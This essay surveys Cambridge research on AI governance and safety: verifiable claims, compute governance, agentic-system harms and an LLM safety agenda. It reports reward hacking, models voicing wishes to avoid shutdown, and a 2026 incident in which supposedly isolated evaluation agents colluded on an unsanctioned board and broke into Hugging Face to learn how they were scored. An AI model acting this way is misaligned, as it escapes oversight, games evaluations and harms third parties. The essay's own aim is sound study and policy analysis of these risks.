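In one of the report's examples, a person wants an AI system to translate sensitive documents and must decide whether to believe the company's promise of privacy. The promise must be more precise before anyone can check it. The company might mean that its staff cannot read the documents, or that nobody can later extract text from a model trained on them.

Suppose the company does train its model on customers' documents. With federated learning, each customer's computer trains a copy of the model and sends back only the changes to the model, so the documents never leave the customer. But a model can memorise parts of its training data, and someone using the finished model might be able to recover them.

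Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding random noise. The report explains the idea with a survey in which each person tosses a coin before answering. Those who get heads tell the truth, and those who get tails toss again and let the second toss choose between yes and no. If p is the true share of yeses, the expected share of yes answers is

½p + ¼

If 35 per cent answer yes, the researcher can infer that the true figure is about 20 per cent. But a yes from any one person proves little, because people whose true answer is no still say yes a quarter of the time.

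The standard definition puts a number, ε, on the strength of the protection. A method M has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set of possible results R,

P(M(D) ∈ R) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ R)

A smaller ε means more privacy and less accurate results. In the survey, people whose true answer is yes answer yes three-quarters of the time, three times as often as people whose true answer is no. ε is therefore ln 3, or about 1.1, a figure that an auditor can check.

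The customer may still misunderstand it. Differential privacy limits how much including a person's data reveals about them, but people can still learn about them in other ways. A model trained on a whole firm's letters could reveal that the firm is about to close, even if no single employee's letters made much difference.

Neither method protects a document that the customer sends to the company for translation. One solution is encrypted computation, in which the model works on data that the company cannot read, though this takes more computing power. Another is a secure enclave, a part of a computer that other programs cannot easily read. In a process called remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement of which software is running. The customer's computer can check the signature before it sends anything.

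Enclaves also have drawbacks. In one test, training an image-recognition model inside an enclave took 12.9 minutes per pass through the data rather than 12.3, and accuracy fell from 92.4 to 90.8 per cent. In 2020 enclaves existed only on general-purpose hardware, not on specialised AI chips, and researchers had already broken the security of some.

The institutional mechanisms test whether the company does what it says. An independent auditor with confidential access can read the audit trail, a log of how people built and ran the system. A red team can try to extract a customer's text, and a bounty can reward outsiders who succeed. If a document leaks anyway, a shared incident report can warn other developers.

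All this effort supports one fairly narrow claim. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that broad claims, such as that a system is safe, matter more to the public but are harder to verify. They added that customers may not demand the evidence, and that people harmed by a false claim may lack the power to do anything about it. They concluded that developers would need regulation as well.

### The shorter version in *Science*

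*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) condensed and updated the report for the journal *Science*. It kept all seven institutional and software mechanisms and dropped the three hardware mechanisms. For the translation customer, it still includes encrypted computation but not the secure enclave.

They also added recent examples. Twitter had offered bounties in July 2021 to researchers who could find bias in the program that cropped its users' pictures, and Rolls-Royce had published a framework of ethical questions for developers to ask. The Partnership on AI was compiling a database of reported AI failures.

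The article explains more clearly than the report why developers don't share their failures voluntarily. Every developer would benefit from reading about the others' mistakes, but only the one that publishes is embarrassed. It suggests that developers could report failures anonymously to a trusted third party until regulators require disclosure.

Belfield contributed expertise in law and policy rather than machine learning, most visibly in the passages on competition law. The 2020 report had warned that American courts do not accept safety as an excuse for agreements that restrict competition, which could make rival companies wary of working together on checks. Belfield wrote about this problem with Shin-Shin Hua, and the article cites their work where it proposes that independent third parties carry out red teaming and audits.

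Cambridge's technical departments are more visible in this article than in the report. Weller, one of five authors who share equal credit after Avin, lists Engineering, CFI and the Turing, and David Krueger lists Engineering and Mila. Avin and Belfield are at CSER, so this is clearly joint work, and it did not depend on Weller alone. The other authors were from OpenAI, Mila, McGill, Toronto, Lausanne, Oxford's engineering department and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford.

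The article's principles for explanations resemble Weller's earlier work. Explanations should give users enough insight, reflect how the model works and not mislead. However, the 2020 report already contained similar points, and neither publication lists who drafted them.

Avin and colleagues noted that trust in people and organisations depends on their motives and integrity as well as their competence, but mostly left motives out of their proposals. This leaves a gap in the article's argument, because a company could pass its audits, pay its bounties and report its incidents while building something most people would not want. The mechanisms would give the public better information about the company, but lawmakers, customers or employees would still have to act on it.

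### Why computing power is easier to govern

A third publication, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), is mainly about hardware. It makes a full argument out of a remark in an appendix to the 2020 report, which called hardware "uniquely governable" because people can count and track chips, whereas data and code are very easy to copy.

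They considered the main ingredients of AI to be data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power, or "compute". A dataset or an algorithm is very hard to take back once it has been published. In the 1970s the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Governments also have no good way to measure talent, and civil liberties limit how they may control it. Chips are physical objects, and two people cannot use the same computing power at the same time.

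Sastry and colleagues listed four properties that make computing power governable. The first is that large amounts are hard to hide. Their example is a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts of power. They assume that each chip can do 990 trillion operations a second and that training uses 30 per cent of this capacity. At that rate, the cluster would need about 195 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for training runs in a 2023 American reporting rule.

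A chip's owner can also stop other people from using it, and anyone with access to chips can count them and measure their speed. Very few companies made the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced, and Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* also estimated that fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022 were high-end AI chips for data centres, so a government could regulate those without affecting phones or games consoles.

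They argued that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would spare start-ups and universities because renting this much compute would cost at least $100 million. That figure looks too low. At their assumed price of $5.60 an hour for each chip, the cost would be about $520 million. Their figure is close to the cost of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is their estimate of the compute used for GPT-4. The correction strengthens their argument that start-ups and universities could not afford such a run in early 2024.

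### What compute could be used for

The authors explored twelve possible policies without endorsing them as a package, and they disagreed about which were desirable. Some would give governments more information about computing power. Cloud companies could check the identity of customers who rent very large amounts of compute and report them, and an international registry could record each sale of an AI chip. A data centre's traffic also gives some clues about its use, because a system that serves the public constantly exchanges data with the internet, while one in training mostly reads data stored nearby.

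Other policies would change who gets compute. Governments could subsidise it for academics, poorer countries or developers of defensive tools, such as software that protects against cyberattacks. Countries could also build advanced AI together, as European states cooperate on particle physics at CERN. The authors warned, though, that a single organisation could become dangerous if an oppressive government controlled it.

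The third group would enforce rules through the chips themselves. A chip could carry a digital licence that a regulator renews periodically, and slow down or stop if the licence expires. Manufacturers could limit how fast chips exchange data with chips outside an approved group, which would make it hard to assemble them into a giant cluster. The most dangerous training runs might need approval from several parties before the chips would start, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them.

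The paper describes these enforcement ideas as "highly speculative". It also warns that an off switch a regulator can use remotely is an attractive target for hackers, citing "Who Controls the off Switch?", a 2010 study by Ross Anderson of the Computer Laboratory and Shailendra Fuloria. As with the malicious-use report, the laboratory's security research informed the argument although nobody from the laboratory was an author.

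Five of the 19 authors worked at OpenAI and four, including Lennart Heim, at GovAI. Much of the evidence about data centres came from earlier work by Heim and Konstantin Pilz of Georgetown University. Yoshua Bengio of Mila was also an author. Belfield, listed under CFI, was third author and one of the three corresponding authors. The other Cambridge authors, Avin, Weller and the economist Diane Coyle, came sixteenth, seventeenth and last on a list in rough order of contribution. Weller's affiliation was again given only as the University. Cambridge therefore helped to lead the policy work, but most of the hardware knowledge seems to have come from elsewhere.

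### The limits of counting operations

Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, needed fewer than 10²³ operations to train. A similarly small model might help to design a pathogen, and rules based on compute would probably not cover it. They also cited researchers who had removed the safety training from one of Meta's language models for $200, using a single chip. Running a model takes far less compute than training it, so rules on large clusters do little once anybody can download the finished model.

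Restrictions also encourage evasion. Buyers can smuggle chips, rent them abroad or link larger numbers of weaker ones, and a country cut off from imports has more reason to build its own industry. The paper also addresses the objection, which it attributes to Thierer and Howard among others, that controls on compute could threaten privacy and concentrate power in governments or a few large companies. It proposes safeguards including leaving small-scale users alone, limiting what regulators may ask for, allowing appeals to the courts, and reviewing thresholds at least once a year.

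The most basic problem is that algorithms improve, so the same ability takes less compute each year. The paper argued that the best models would keep advancing and would still need the most compute, so regulators could watch the few companies that reached each new level of ability first.

Later evidence suggests this problem is serious. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. If that rate held, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations would need about 2.8 × 10²⁴ two years later. At the paper's prices, the cost would fall from roughly $520 million to about $15 million, even if chips got no cheaper.

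Another difficulty, which Sastry and colleagues noted, is that leading laboratories increasingly withhold how much compute they used to train their main models. This weakens one of the twelve policies, judging developers' abilities from public information about their compute. The people who run the chips can measure compute easily but outsiders can't, so regulators would need reports or inspections.

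Compute still matters. Researchers need it to test new ideas as well as to train models, so it probably helps drive progress in algorithms too. The evidence is strongest against fixed compute thresholds for a single training run. Rules based on how many chips a company owns or rents depend less on the efficiency of any one run, but they reveal less about what the company is building.

### What governments and companies adopted

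Several of the recommendations have since become law or common practice, but it is much harder to show that these publications were the reason. The clearest case against a direct influence is the American reporting rule. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, to report large clusters and to share the results of red-team tests. The compute paper came out in February 2024 and describes the order as something that already existed. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.)

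The 2020 report came before the order, but red teaming was already routine in computer security, and the report noted that a growing number of AI laboratories had red teams. Heim and Janet Egan proposed identity checks for foreign cloud customers, similar to those in the order, in 2023, before they co-wrote the compute paper, and neither was at Cambridge.

European law also overlaps with the recommendations. Avin and colleagues noted, without claiming credit, that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act included incident sharing, audit trails and third-party auditors. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 requires logging and the reporting of serious incidents for high-risk systems. Its compute threshold for general-purpose models is 10²⁵ operations, so it can cover models that the American rule would have missed.

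The centres could also advise the European Commission directly. CSER lists a response to the Commission's consultation on AI by Belfield, José Hernández-Orallo, Ó hÉigeartaigh and two colleagues. The response is evidence that they tried to influence European policy, but so did many others, and showing that it affected the law would require a record of officials using their advice.

Governments have also begun to give academics more computing power, through the National AI Research Resource in the United States and a similar programme in Britain. This was the tenth recommendation of the 2020 report, but the report cites three earlier publications that had already recommended it.

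Twitter's bias bounty closely fits the third recommendation and came 15 months after the report. But JB Rubinovitz, a co-author of the report, had already suggested bias bounties in 2018, and the *Science* article does not give the source of Twitter's idea. The Partnership on AI had started its incident database before the report appeared.

Wider adoption may not have solved the problem that Brundage and colleagues addressed. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that, after a decade of work on responsible AI, the market still cannot distinguish responsible systems from imitations and so does not reward them. It attributes this to evaluations that test a model in isolation rather than its effects in the real world. In the translation example, a company could prove that its noise meets a mathematical standard without showing that customers are any better off.

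## The alignment group in Engineering and its work with the centres, 2021–2024

David Krueger joined CBL as an assistant professor in 2021, the year he co-wrote the *Science* article. He led a research group on deep learning (the training of large neural networks) and AI alignment. He had gone into AI because he worried about its effects on society, particularly the risk of human extinction. In *David Krueger*, a Future of Life Institute profile from his Cambridge years, he called reducing that risk the primary goal of his work. He thought technical research might be important but probably not decisive. He also thought that governance would need AI experts and that most good work on it would cross disciplines, which made him a willing partner for CSER in Engineering.

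### The group and its research

Some people in CBL were interested in alignment before Krueger arrived. A seminar on possible solutions to the value alignment problem was still meeting in the lab's seminar room in June 2019, and the University of Cambridge's *Engineering Safe AI* lists 38 of its talks. Krueger brought a research group with its own doctoral students and papers.

Much of the group's research was about systems that pursue the wrong goal. Krueger described some of the results in a University of Cambridge interview, *How can AI safety research reduce the risks of AI?* (2023). A system can learn the wrong goal even when its designers have specified the right one. For example, a robot that trains in rooms where the bin always stands by the door may learn to carry rubbish to the door instead of to the bin. Even a tiny error in the reward function, the formula that scores a system's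 behaviour in training, can make a high score unsafe to pursue. Krueger had also studied manipulation. In a simulated recommendation service, an AI system meant to find suitable content for its users instead made them more predictable.

These results matter for governance because a system that behaves well in a regulator's tests may behave differently afterwards. Krueger told the interviewer that the science of evaluating advanced models was immature and that developers mostly assessed their own models. By then he was a research director at the Frontier AI Taskforce, a British government body working on such evaluations. That post was his best-documented governance role, and it was outside CSER and CFI.

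### What the CSER affiliation involved

Krueger was a CSER research affiliate by November 2023, when the interview appeared, but it is unclear when he became one. In January 2025, CSER listed him as one of 26 research affiliates but did not describe any of their duties.

There is no public record that CSER paid Krueger, gave his group space, supervised students with him or had him run seminars. The acknowledgements of his group's main paper with the centres give some indirect evidence about funding. They list Open Philanthropy, the Effective Ventures Foundation, Longview Philanthropy and several other funders of individual authors, including the Leverhulme Trust, which supported Adrian Weller through CFI. They do not list CSER as a funder, but they include thanks to Shahar Avin of CSER for comments, so there was some contact beyond the listed affiliation.

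The missing records do not prove that nothing else happened, but they leave the case for a working relationship depending largely on two publications.

### What makes a system agentic

In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) tried to anticipate what would go wrong as AI systems did more on their own. They presented the paper in Chicago that June at the conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, where Weller and Umang Bhatt had earlier presented their interview study.

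Fourteen of the 22 authors were at Cambridge, among them Krueger, Weller, Bhatt and several students. Only John Burden, who studied how to evaluate AI, listed a centre (CSER) as an affiliation. Since Krueger was in Engineering, the paper counts as joint work. But Krueger, Alan Chan of Mila and Tegan Maharaj of Toronto contributed most to its direction. Eleven authors made major contributions to the writing, seven of them at Cambridge, but Burden, Weller and Bhatt were not among them. The project seems to have been mainly the work of Krueger's circle in Cambridge and Montreal, with the centres playing a smaller part.

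Chan and colleagues treated agency as a matter of degree rather than dividing systems into agents and non-agents. They named four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination, and used the task of writing a literature review as an example. Someone using a search engine has to type the queries, open the papers, follow up the bibliographies and write the text, whereas a research agent needs only the topic. In 2023 WebGPT, a language model that could browse the web, already did this to some extent.

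| Characteristic | What it means | Search engine | Research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | The system can reach a goal without instructions on how | Low: the user chooses every query and every paper | High: the system decides what to look for and what is relevant |
| Directness of impact | The system affects the world with no person in between | Low: it shows links, and the user acts on them | Low if it only delivers a draft, high if it can also send emails or run experiments |
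| Goal-directedness | The system acts as if its purpose were to achieve a measurable objective | Moderate, if its makers train it to rank pages by expected clicks | High, if its makers train it to write reviews that score well |
| Long-term planning | The system's decisions depend on one another over time | Low: each search stands alone | High: each step depends on what the system has already found |

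A search engine therefore has some agency, and a research agent could have a moderate amount or a great deal, depending on which tools its owner connects to it. Giving the agent an email account, for example, increases its agency without changing the model.

The idea resembles principal–agent theory, which economists use to study delegation. A principal, such as a shareholder, gives a task to an agent, such as a manager, who knows more about the work and may want something different. Chan and colleagues put people in the role of principal and software in the role of agent. They also distinguished agency from autonomy. They considered a factory robot autonomous but not agentic, because it can run for a long time without an operator yet affects only the product it is making. They made no claims about consciousness or whether machines are moral agents.

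The paper lacks a way to combine the four characteristics to compare the agency of different systems. For example, a trading program may act directly on the market without planning far ahead, while a research agent may plan for hours but be able only to write. The paper proposes banning the use of systems above a set level of agency in fields such as energy, finance, health care or the military, but a regulator could not apply that rule without a measure of agency. Chan and colleagues recognised the need and called for researchers to develop one.

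### Why they expected more agency

Most of their reasons for expecting more agentic systems were about incentives. A company that needs fewer people to supervise its software can do the same work more cheaply. Software that is free to choose its own method may also find a better one, as the Go program AlphaGo did when it baffled onlookers with a move against the champion Lee Sedol. Armed forces may fear that rivals will act faster than human commanders can. Researchers want to make discoveries, and their employers and governments want the prestige.

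Agency might also increase without anybody intending it. Researchers had found that large language models reason much better if the user simply asks them to think step by step, and reasoning helps with long tasks.

Chan and colleagues predicted that, even without a major breakthrough, training larger models with more data and computing power would probably produce appreciably more agentic systems. They did not predict that systems far more agentic than those already in development would come soon. They also thought that companies would deploy the new systems despite their failures, because investment and hype outweighed the reasons for caution.

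One objection to such forecasts is that they make technology sound unstoppable, which gives developers an excuse and discourages regulators from acting. Chan and colleagues answered that people can campaign to ban a use of AI and also work on making it less harmful in case the campaign fails. Their answer is reasonable, though they admitted that working to reduce the harm can also make the technology seem inevitable.

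### The harms they foresaw

Some of the harms would build up slowly. A recommendation system that plans ahead to keep people watching has an incentive to change what they want, since that may be easier than satisfying their existing tastes. No single recommendation does much damage, so the harm may be large and hard to reverse by the time anyone measures it. Chan and colleagues cited evidence that one rent-setting algorithm might have contributed significantly to higher housing costs across the United States.

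They were also concerned about who would hold power. A government might hand tax policy to a system that seemed better at it than officials, or thousands of organisations might each delegate a little of their work. No single organisation would give up much, but together they could leave people with little control over how their society runs. Democratic accountability would also suffer, because an explanation of one decision may reveal little about a long plan, and citizens cannot meaningfully consent to a policy if nobody can give them the reasons for it.

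Alternatively, power might concentrate among the "coding elite", a term from earlier research for the developers, executives, investors and professors who control the software that others depend on. Large companies could afford the biggest models, so they would profit most from the most agentic systems. People could lose control to machines even as these companies gain power, because a company can profit from a system, and use it to dominate its customers, without fully controlling what the system does.

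Chan and colleagues also warned of unintended behaviour such as reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. For example, a program trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners left the course and went round in circles because this earned more points than finishing the race. The same failure in finance or medicine could be extremely harmful.

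Many different goals also give a system a reason to acquire the same things, such as money or influence over people. In an experiment, language models with more reinforcement learning, or training by reward, had more often expressed a wish to gain wealth or avoid shutdown. Chan and colleagues treated this result cautiously because expressing a goal is different from pursuing it.

### Does talk of agency excuse developers?

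Calling software an agent can sound like an excuse, because it suggests that the system made the decision and perhaps nobody at the company did. Some critics call AI agency a myth for this reason, arguing that the word hides the engineers who design the systems and the often exploited workers whose labour makes them possible.

Chan and colleagues agreed that these people are easy to overlook, but drew the opposite conclusion about the word "agency". They used it to describe how a system operates, and held that responsibility stays with people. An employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, even though the employee chose what to do. They wanted regulators to consider the commercial pressures and company cultures that drive the release of systems, as well as individual developers. They also argued that denying that software can have agency is risky, because people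 who think it impossible will not notice when they give up their own agency.

In a survey they cited, respondents who read about fictional robots tended to hold the developers morally responsible, which suggests that the public does not readily make the mistake that critics fear. However, real companies with lawyers may be more successful at shifting the blame than these fictional cases suggest.

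The comparison with employers also has a weakness. A claim of negligent hiring usually depends on what the employer knew or should have found out, but the paper is about systems whose makers cannot fully foresee their behaviour. A developer could use that as a defence. But a company that knows it cannot predict what its system will do has a strong reason to restrict the system's access to the world or not to release it, so the harm may be preventable even if its details are a surprise.

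### The forecast in late 2026

Systems have become more agentic faster than Chan and colleagues were willing to predict. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents, working unaided, completed an estimated 46 per cent of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March.

The paper was less accurate about the causes of progress. It predicted that gains would come mainly from larger models, more data and more computing power. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities, although he still thought computing power was perhaps the most important resource for research. The paper was also too pessimistic about regulation. It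 described no clear possibility of regulating the development of such systems in the near future, but the American reporting rule came four months after the conference and the EU adopted its AI Act the next year.

Reward hacking now happens outside boat-racing games. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the evaluation group METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. The agents had a goal tied to a score, freedom in how to pursue it and the means to reach other people's computers, the combination that Chan and colleagues had warned about.

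In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The software's agency did not stop the state from blaming the company. But because the state alleged that the attack was foreseeable, OpenAI could still argue that nobody could have predicted what the agents would do.

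The predictions about power are much harder to check. The paper gives no way to measure how much control a society has lost, and many things besides AI agents affect how much say people have in their government.

### An agenda for research on language models

Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) covered many more topics in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, identifying 18 unsolved problems and posing more than 200 research questions, each roughly the size of a doctoral thesis. Krueger (2024) wrote on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, that Usman Anwar, his second-year doctoral student, had conceived and led the project. The agenda came out in April 2024, and a machine learning journal published it that September with 42 authors, six of them at Cambridge.

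Anwar and colleagues called a system aligned if it is trying to do what its developer intends, and safe if it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harm. An aligned system can therefore be dangerous, for example if it tries but fails or if its developer means harm. They used "assurance" to mean any evidence that a system is aligned or safe, including tests, explanations of its behaviour and proof that its developer followed good practice.

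They sorted the problems into three groups. Seven concern scientific understanding of language models, six concern the methods for building and deploying them, and five are "sociotechnical", meaning they involve society as well as the technology.

One problem in the scientific understanding of models is how they learn from a prompt. If for every possible behaviour there is some prompt that produces it, no amount of safety training could rule out jailbreaks, the prompts that get round a model's safeguards. An earlier mathematical proof showed that a fairly small model can be this flexible in principle. But the proof required specially chosen parameters and unrealistically long prompts, so it is unclear whether it applies to models that companies train in the ordinary way.

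The agenda also covers concerns raised in the 2023 paper. Instructions in ordinary language leave out much of what the user wants, so an agent may do damage while filling in the gaps. Agents that are safe alone may be unsafe in a group, because copies of the same model can all fail in the same way and agents can collude. One of the research questions is whether groups of agents organise themselves, and it appears from the attack on Hugging Face that they can.

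The methods for making models safe also had serious gaps. Krueger and Anwar wrote in the post that fine-tuning, the further training developers use to shape a model's behaviour, tends to hide harmful abilities instead of removing them. They wanted more research on removing such abilities, including ones nobody has yet discovered. They also thought researchers were neglecting data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data.

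The sociotechnical problems range from whose values a model should follow to its effects on jobs and inequality. The last one on the agenda is governance, which shows most clearly why the two kinds of work depend on each other. For example, a government could require developers to follow good practice in training, but inspectors would need technical tools to check compliance, and few existed. Anwar and colleagues considered rules on use, deployment, development, data and computing power, and concluded that none was yet well enough developed.

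### What the centres contributed to the agenda

The agenda was joint work between Engineering, where Anwar and Krueger were based, and the Cambridge centres, which mostly gave advice. Two of its Cambridge authors, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and the CFI researcher Giulio Corsi, came from the centres and had an "advisory role", as did Krueger. José Hernández-Orallo is credited with a major contribution, but he gave Valencia as his affiliation.

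Neither the paper nor the project's website credits individual sections to anyone, though some guesses are easy to make. The problem of estimating what models can do includes measuring their generality, which Hernández-Orallo had studied for years. The governance section argues against relying on voluntary compliance, citing a 2023 study of companies' safety policies by Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. It also cites the reports on verifiable claims and computing power that Avin and Haydn Belfield had helped to write. These citations show that the paper drew on the centres' research, but not who wrote the passages.

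Thirteen of the agenda's 18 problems are fully technical, which reflects who led it. Krueger and Anwar warned that "an excessively narrow technical focus is itself a critical challenge", and the paper acknowledges that putting the social problems in a separate section oversimplifies their close connection to the technical ones. This separation may have made it easier for specialists to contribute, but it also allowed a technical author to finish a section without discussing it with anyone in governance.

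A reader of the forum post raised a related concern about the phrase "safety-performance trade-offs". Krueger had illustrated such a trade-off with a paperweight, an "AI system" that is perfectly safe but useless. The reader accepted the phrase for current models but feared that it would mislead people in governance, most of whom would never read the paper's caveats. Lower performance may reduce the minimum risk a system poses without making it safe. Krueger found the point interesting and said he would keep looking for a better term.

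The worry Krueger most obviously shared with CSER was extinction, but neither of the two collaborations was mainly about it. The agenda leaves out speculative dangers by design, and Krueger told the forum that existential safety was not its focus, though he saw a growing overlap with mainstream research. The 2023 paper was written for a conference whose members mostly studied discrimination and other present harms. These subjects probably attracted co-authors who would not have signed a paper about human extinction.

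### Krueger's move to Montreal

In 2024 Krueger left Cambridge for the University of Montreal, where he had earned his doctorate, and rejoined Mila. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, appointed him to one of its AI chairs in 2025. He still does both research and advocacy. According to openparliament.ca, he told Canadian parliamentarians that the world was not yet taking the steps needed to reduce the risk of extinction, and that nobody knew how to control a superintelligent system.

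Krueger kept his CSER title after leaving his job in Engineering. CSER still listed him as a research affiliate in January 2025, and Mila's *David Scott Krueger* still includes the centre among his affiliations. Neither source describes anything he has done with CSER since the move. Of the five publications selected in CIFAR's *David Krueger*, only the 2023 paper on agents has a co-author from CSER or CFI.

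The same list that still named Krueger as an affiliate included Burden among CSER's former staff. By then, both had left the posts they held when they co-wrote the 2023 paper, Krueger as a professor in Engineering and Burden as a researcher at CSER. Katherine Collins, another of the paper's Cambridge authors, worked with CFI again on the general scales for evaluating AI. Hernández-Orallo's evaluation project had been running since before Krueger arrived and did not depend on him.

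## One institute for three centres, 2023–2026

By the time Krueger left for Montreal in 2024, CSER and CFI belonged to a new Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH), together with a centre that builds AI systems. In principle, this gave both of them technical colleagues, so they didn't have to rely on one professor in Engineering. The two older centres had already been working together on AI for several years through the AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR) programme.

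### AI:FAR

According to its website, the AI: Futures and Responsibility programme (AI:FAR) is a collaboration between CFI and CSER. It was running by 2020, though its exact starting date is unclear. CSER lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as the programme's director.

Its members study how AI might affect society in extreme or lasting ways, look for ways to reduce the risks, and try to persuade governments and companies to adopt them. AI: Futures and Responsibility's *Research themes* describes some of their early work. During the pandemic, Asaf Tzachor, Jess Whittlestone, Lalitha Sundaram and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined the ethical problems of rushing AI into use in a crisis. "Canaries in Technology Mines", by Cremer and Whittlestone, described milestones that might give early warning of a breakthrough in AI, and won the best paper award at a workshop that Ó hÉigeartaigh helped organise. Another paper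 matched safety problems, such as inputs designed to fool a system, with different lines of AI research.

The programme's publications also include the 2020 report on verifiable claims. According to AI: Futures and Responsibility's *Futures and foresight*, they include the generality measure and *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* as well. AI:FAR is therefore largely a shared name for research that the two centres' staff were doing anyway.

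The institute did not bring in the technical departments. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) lists 14 past and present people on its programme *AI: Futures and responsibility*, and none is listed with a post in Engineering or Computer Science. The list is incomplete, as it omits Shahar Avin, who worked on several of the programme's papers from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. But the computer scientists on it, John Burden and José Hernández-Orallo, did their technical research at CFI and in Valencia.

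AI:FAR now concentrates on evaluating and governing powerful general-purpose AI, and its director has gained direct access to European regulators. In 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh, Hernández-Orallo and their CFI colleague Lorenzo Pacchiardi joined a panel of 60 independent experts who advise the EU on carrying out its AI Act, the Institute for Technology and Humanity announced. The members nominated Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair, according to the European Commission, and on 9 October they held a special meeting about incidents in which people had lost control of AI models. The appointments are much better evidence of access than the centres' earlier response to a public consultation, but they do not give CFI a formal role because the experts serve in a personal capacity.

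### What changed in November 2023

The Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH) opened on 21 November 2023. It took in CSER, CFI and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA), with the philosopher Stephen Cave of CFI as director. As of 2026, Cave and CHIA's director, Anna Korhonen, run it together, according to ITH's *People* page.

The institute is part of the School of Arts and Humanities. CBL stayed in Engineering. Engineering and the Department of Computer Science and Technology both remained in the School of Technology, so no machine learning group in either department gained a new head or budget when ITH opened.

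Its leaders nevertheless described ITH as a way to unite those developing AI with those investigating its implications. In the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, Korhonen said that it would bring these groups together, and that people trained in the humanities should inform a technology that scientists and engineers had mostly developed alone. Cave said that the engineering of new technology and the ethics behind it were now "under one umbrella", and that every project at the institute involved several disciplines. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk also presented integration as the institute's mission in *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (2023).

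The three centres share an address at 16 Mill Lane, a website and a staff list of 53 people. In June 2026 the University advertised a permanent post managing the whole institute. CFI and CHIA also share a postgraduate coordinator, who appears on both centres' lists.

Research and teaching remain more separate. Academics at ITH still belong to a particular centre, as do the degrees listed in Mapping the Arts and Humanities' *Institute for Technology and Humanity, University of Cambridge*. CFI has a part-time master's in AI ethics and society and a full-time one in the ethics of AI, data and algorithms. CSER has a master's in global risk and resilience, and CHIA has a master's and a doctorate in human-inspired AI. The part-time course is older than the institute, and the University calls it the first master's degree in AI ethics in Britain.

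### CHIA and its links to the departments

CHIA also existed before ITH. It announced its first funding partnership, with Google, a month before ITH's launch. CHIA's researchers design systems around the people who will use them. At the launch, Korhonen pointed to doctoral student Aleesha Hamid, who was improving software that lets people with severe physical disabilities type with their eyes. Other researchers were trying to extend language technology beyond widely spoken languages such as English and Chinese to at least a thousand more.

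Korhonen works on natural language processing, which means getting computers to handle human language. Her chair is in the Faculty of Modern and Medieval Languages and Linguistics, so even CHIA, the technical member of ITH, has a director from outside the technical departments, though many of her senior colleagues at CHIA come from those departments.

| Person | Role at CHIA | Cambridge post or training elsewhere |
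|---|---|---|
| Anna Korhonen | Director | Professor in Languages and Linguistics |
| Per Ola Kristensson | Co-director | Professor in Engineering |
| Fumiya Iida | Associate director | Professor in Engineering |
| Mateja Jamnik | Associate director | Professor in Computer Science |
| Hatice Gunes | Associate director | Professor in Computer Science |
| Richard Turner | Listed academic | Professor of machine learning in Engineering |
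| Adrian Weller | Listed academic | Engineering and CFI |
| Umang Bhatt | Assistant professor | Doctorate in Engineering |

These connections are wider than any CSER or CFI had with the two departments, and they no longer depend on Weller. However, CHIA also lists professors of music, law and macroeconomics, and being listed does not show how much time someone spends there. Kristensson, Iida, Jamnik and Gunes have named roles in running the centre, which is stronger evidence of involvement. Neil Lawrence of Computer Science is not listed.

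CHIA's fellows include Burden, Hernández-Orallo, Pacchiardi and Irene Testini, who all work on evaluating AI at CFI. Alva Markelius, who co-wrote the 2023 paper on agentic systems with members of Krueger's group, now sits on CHIA's committee for early-career researchers and belongs to a robotics laboratory. These links do not make CHIA a partner of CSER, whose concerns are further from its own.

Bhatt's career is the best example of what the older links could lead to. He took his doctorate under Weller in Engineering's machine learning group. According to the group, CFI's Trust and Transparency project helped fund him with donations from Google. He was a student fellow at CFI from 2019 to 2023, then took a post at New York University. ITH, which had absorbed CFI, later hired him as Assistant Professor in Trustworthy AI, announcing his return to Cambridge in October 2025.

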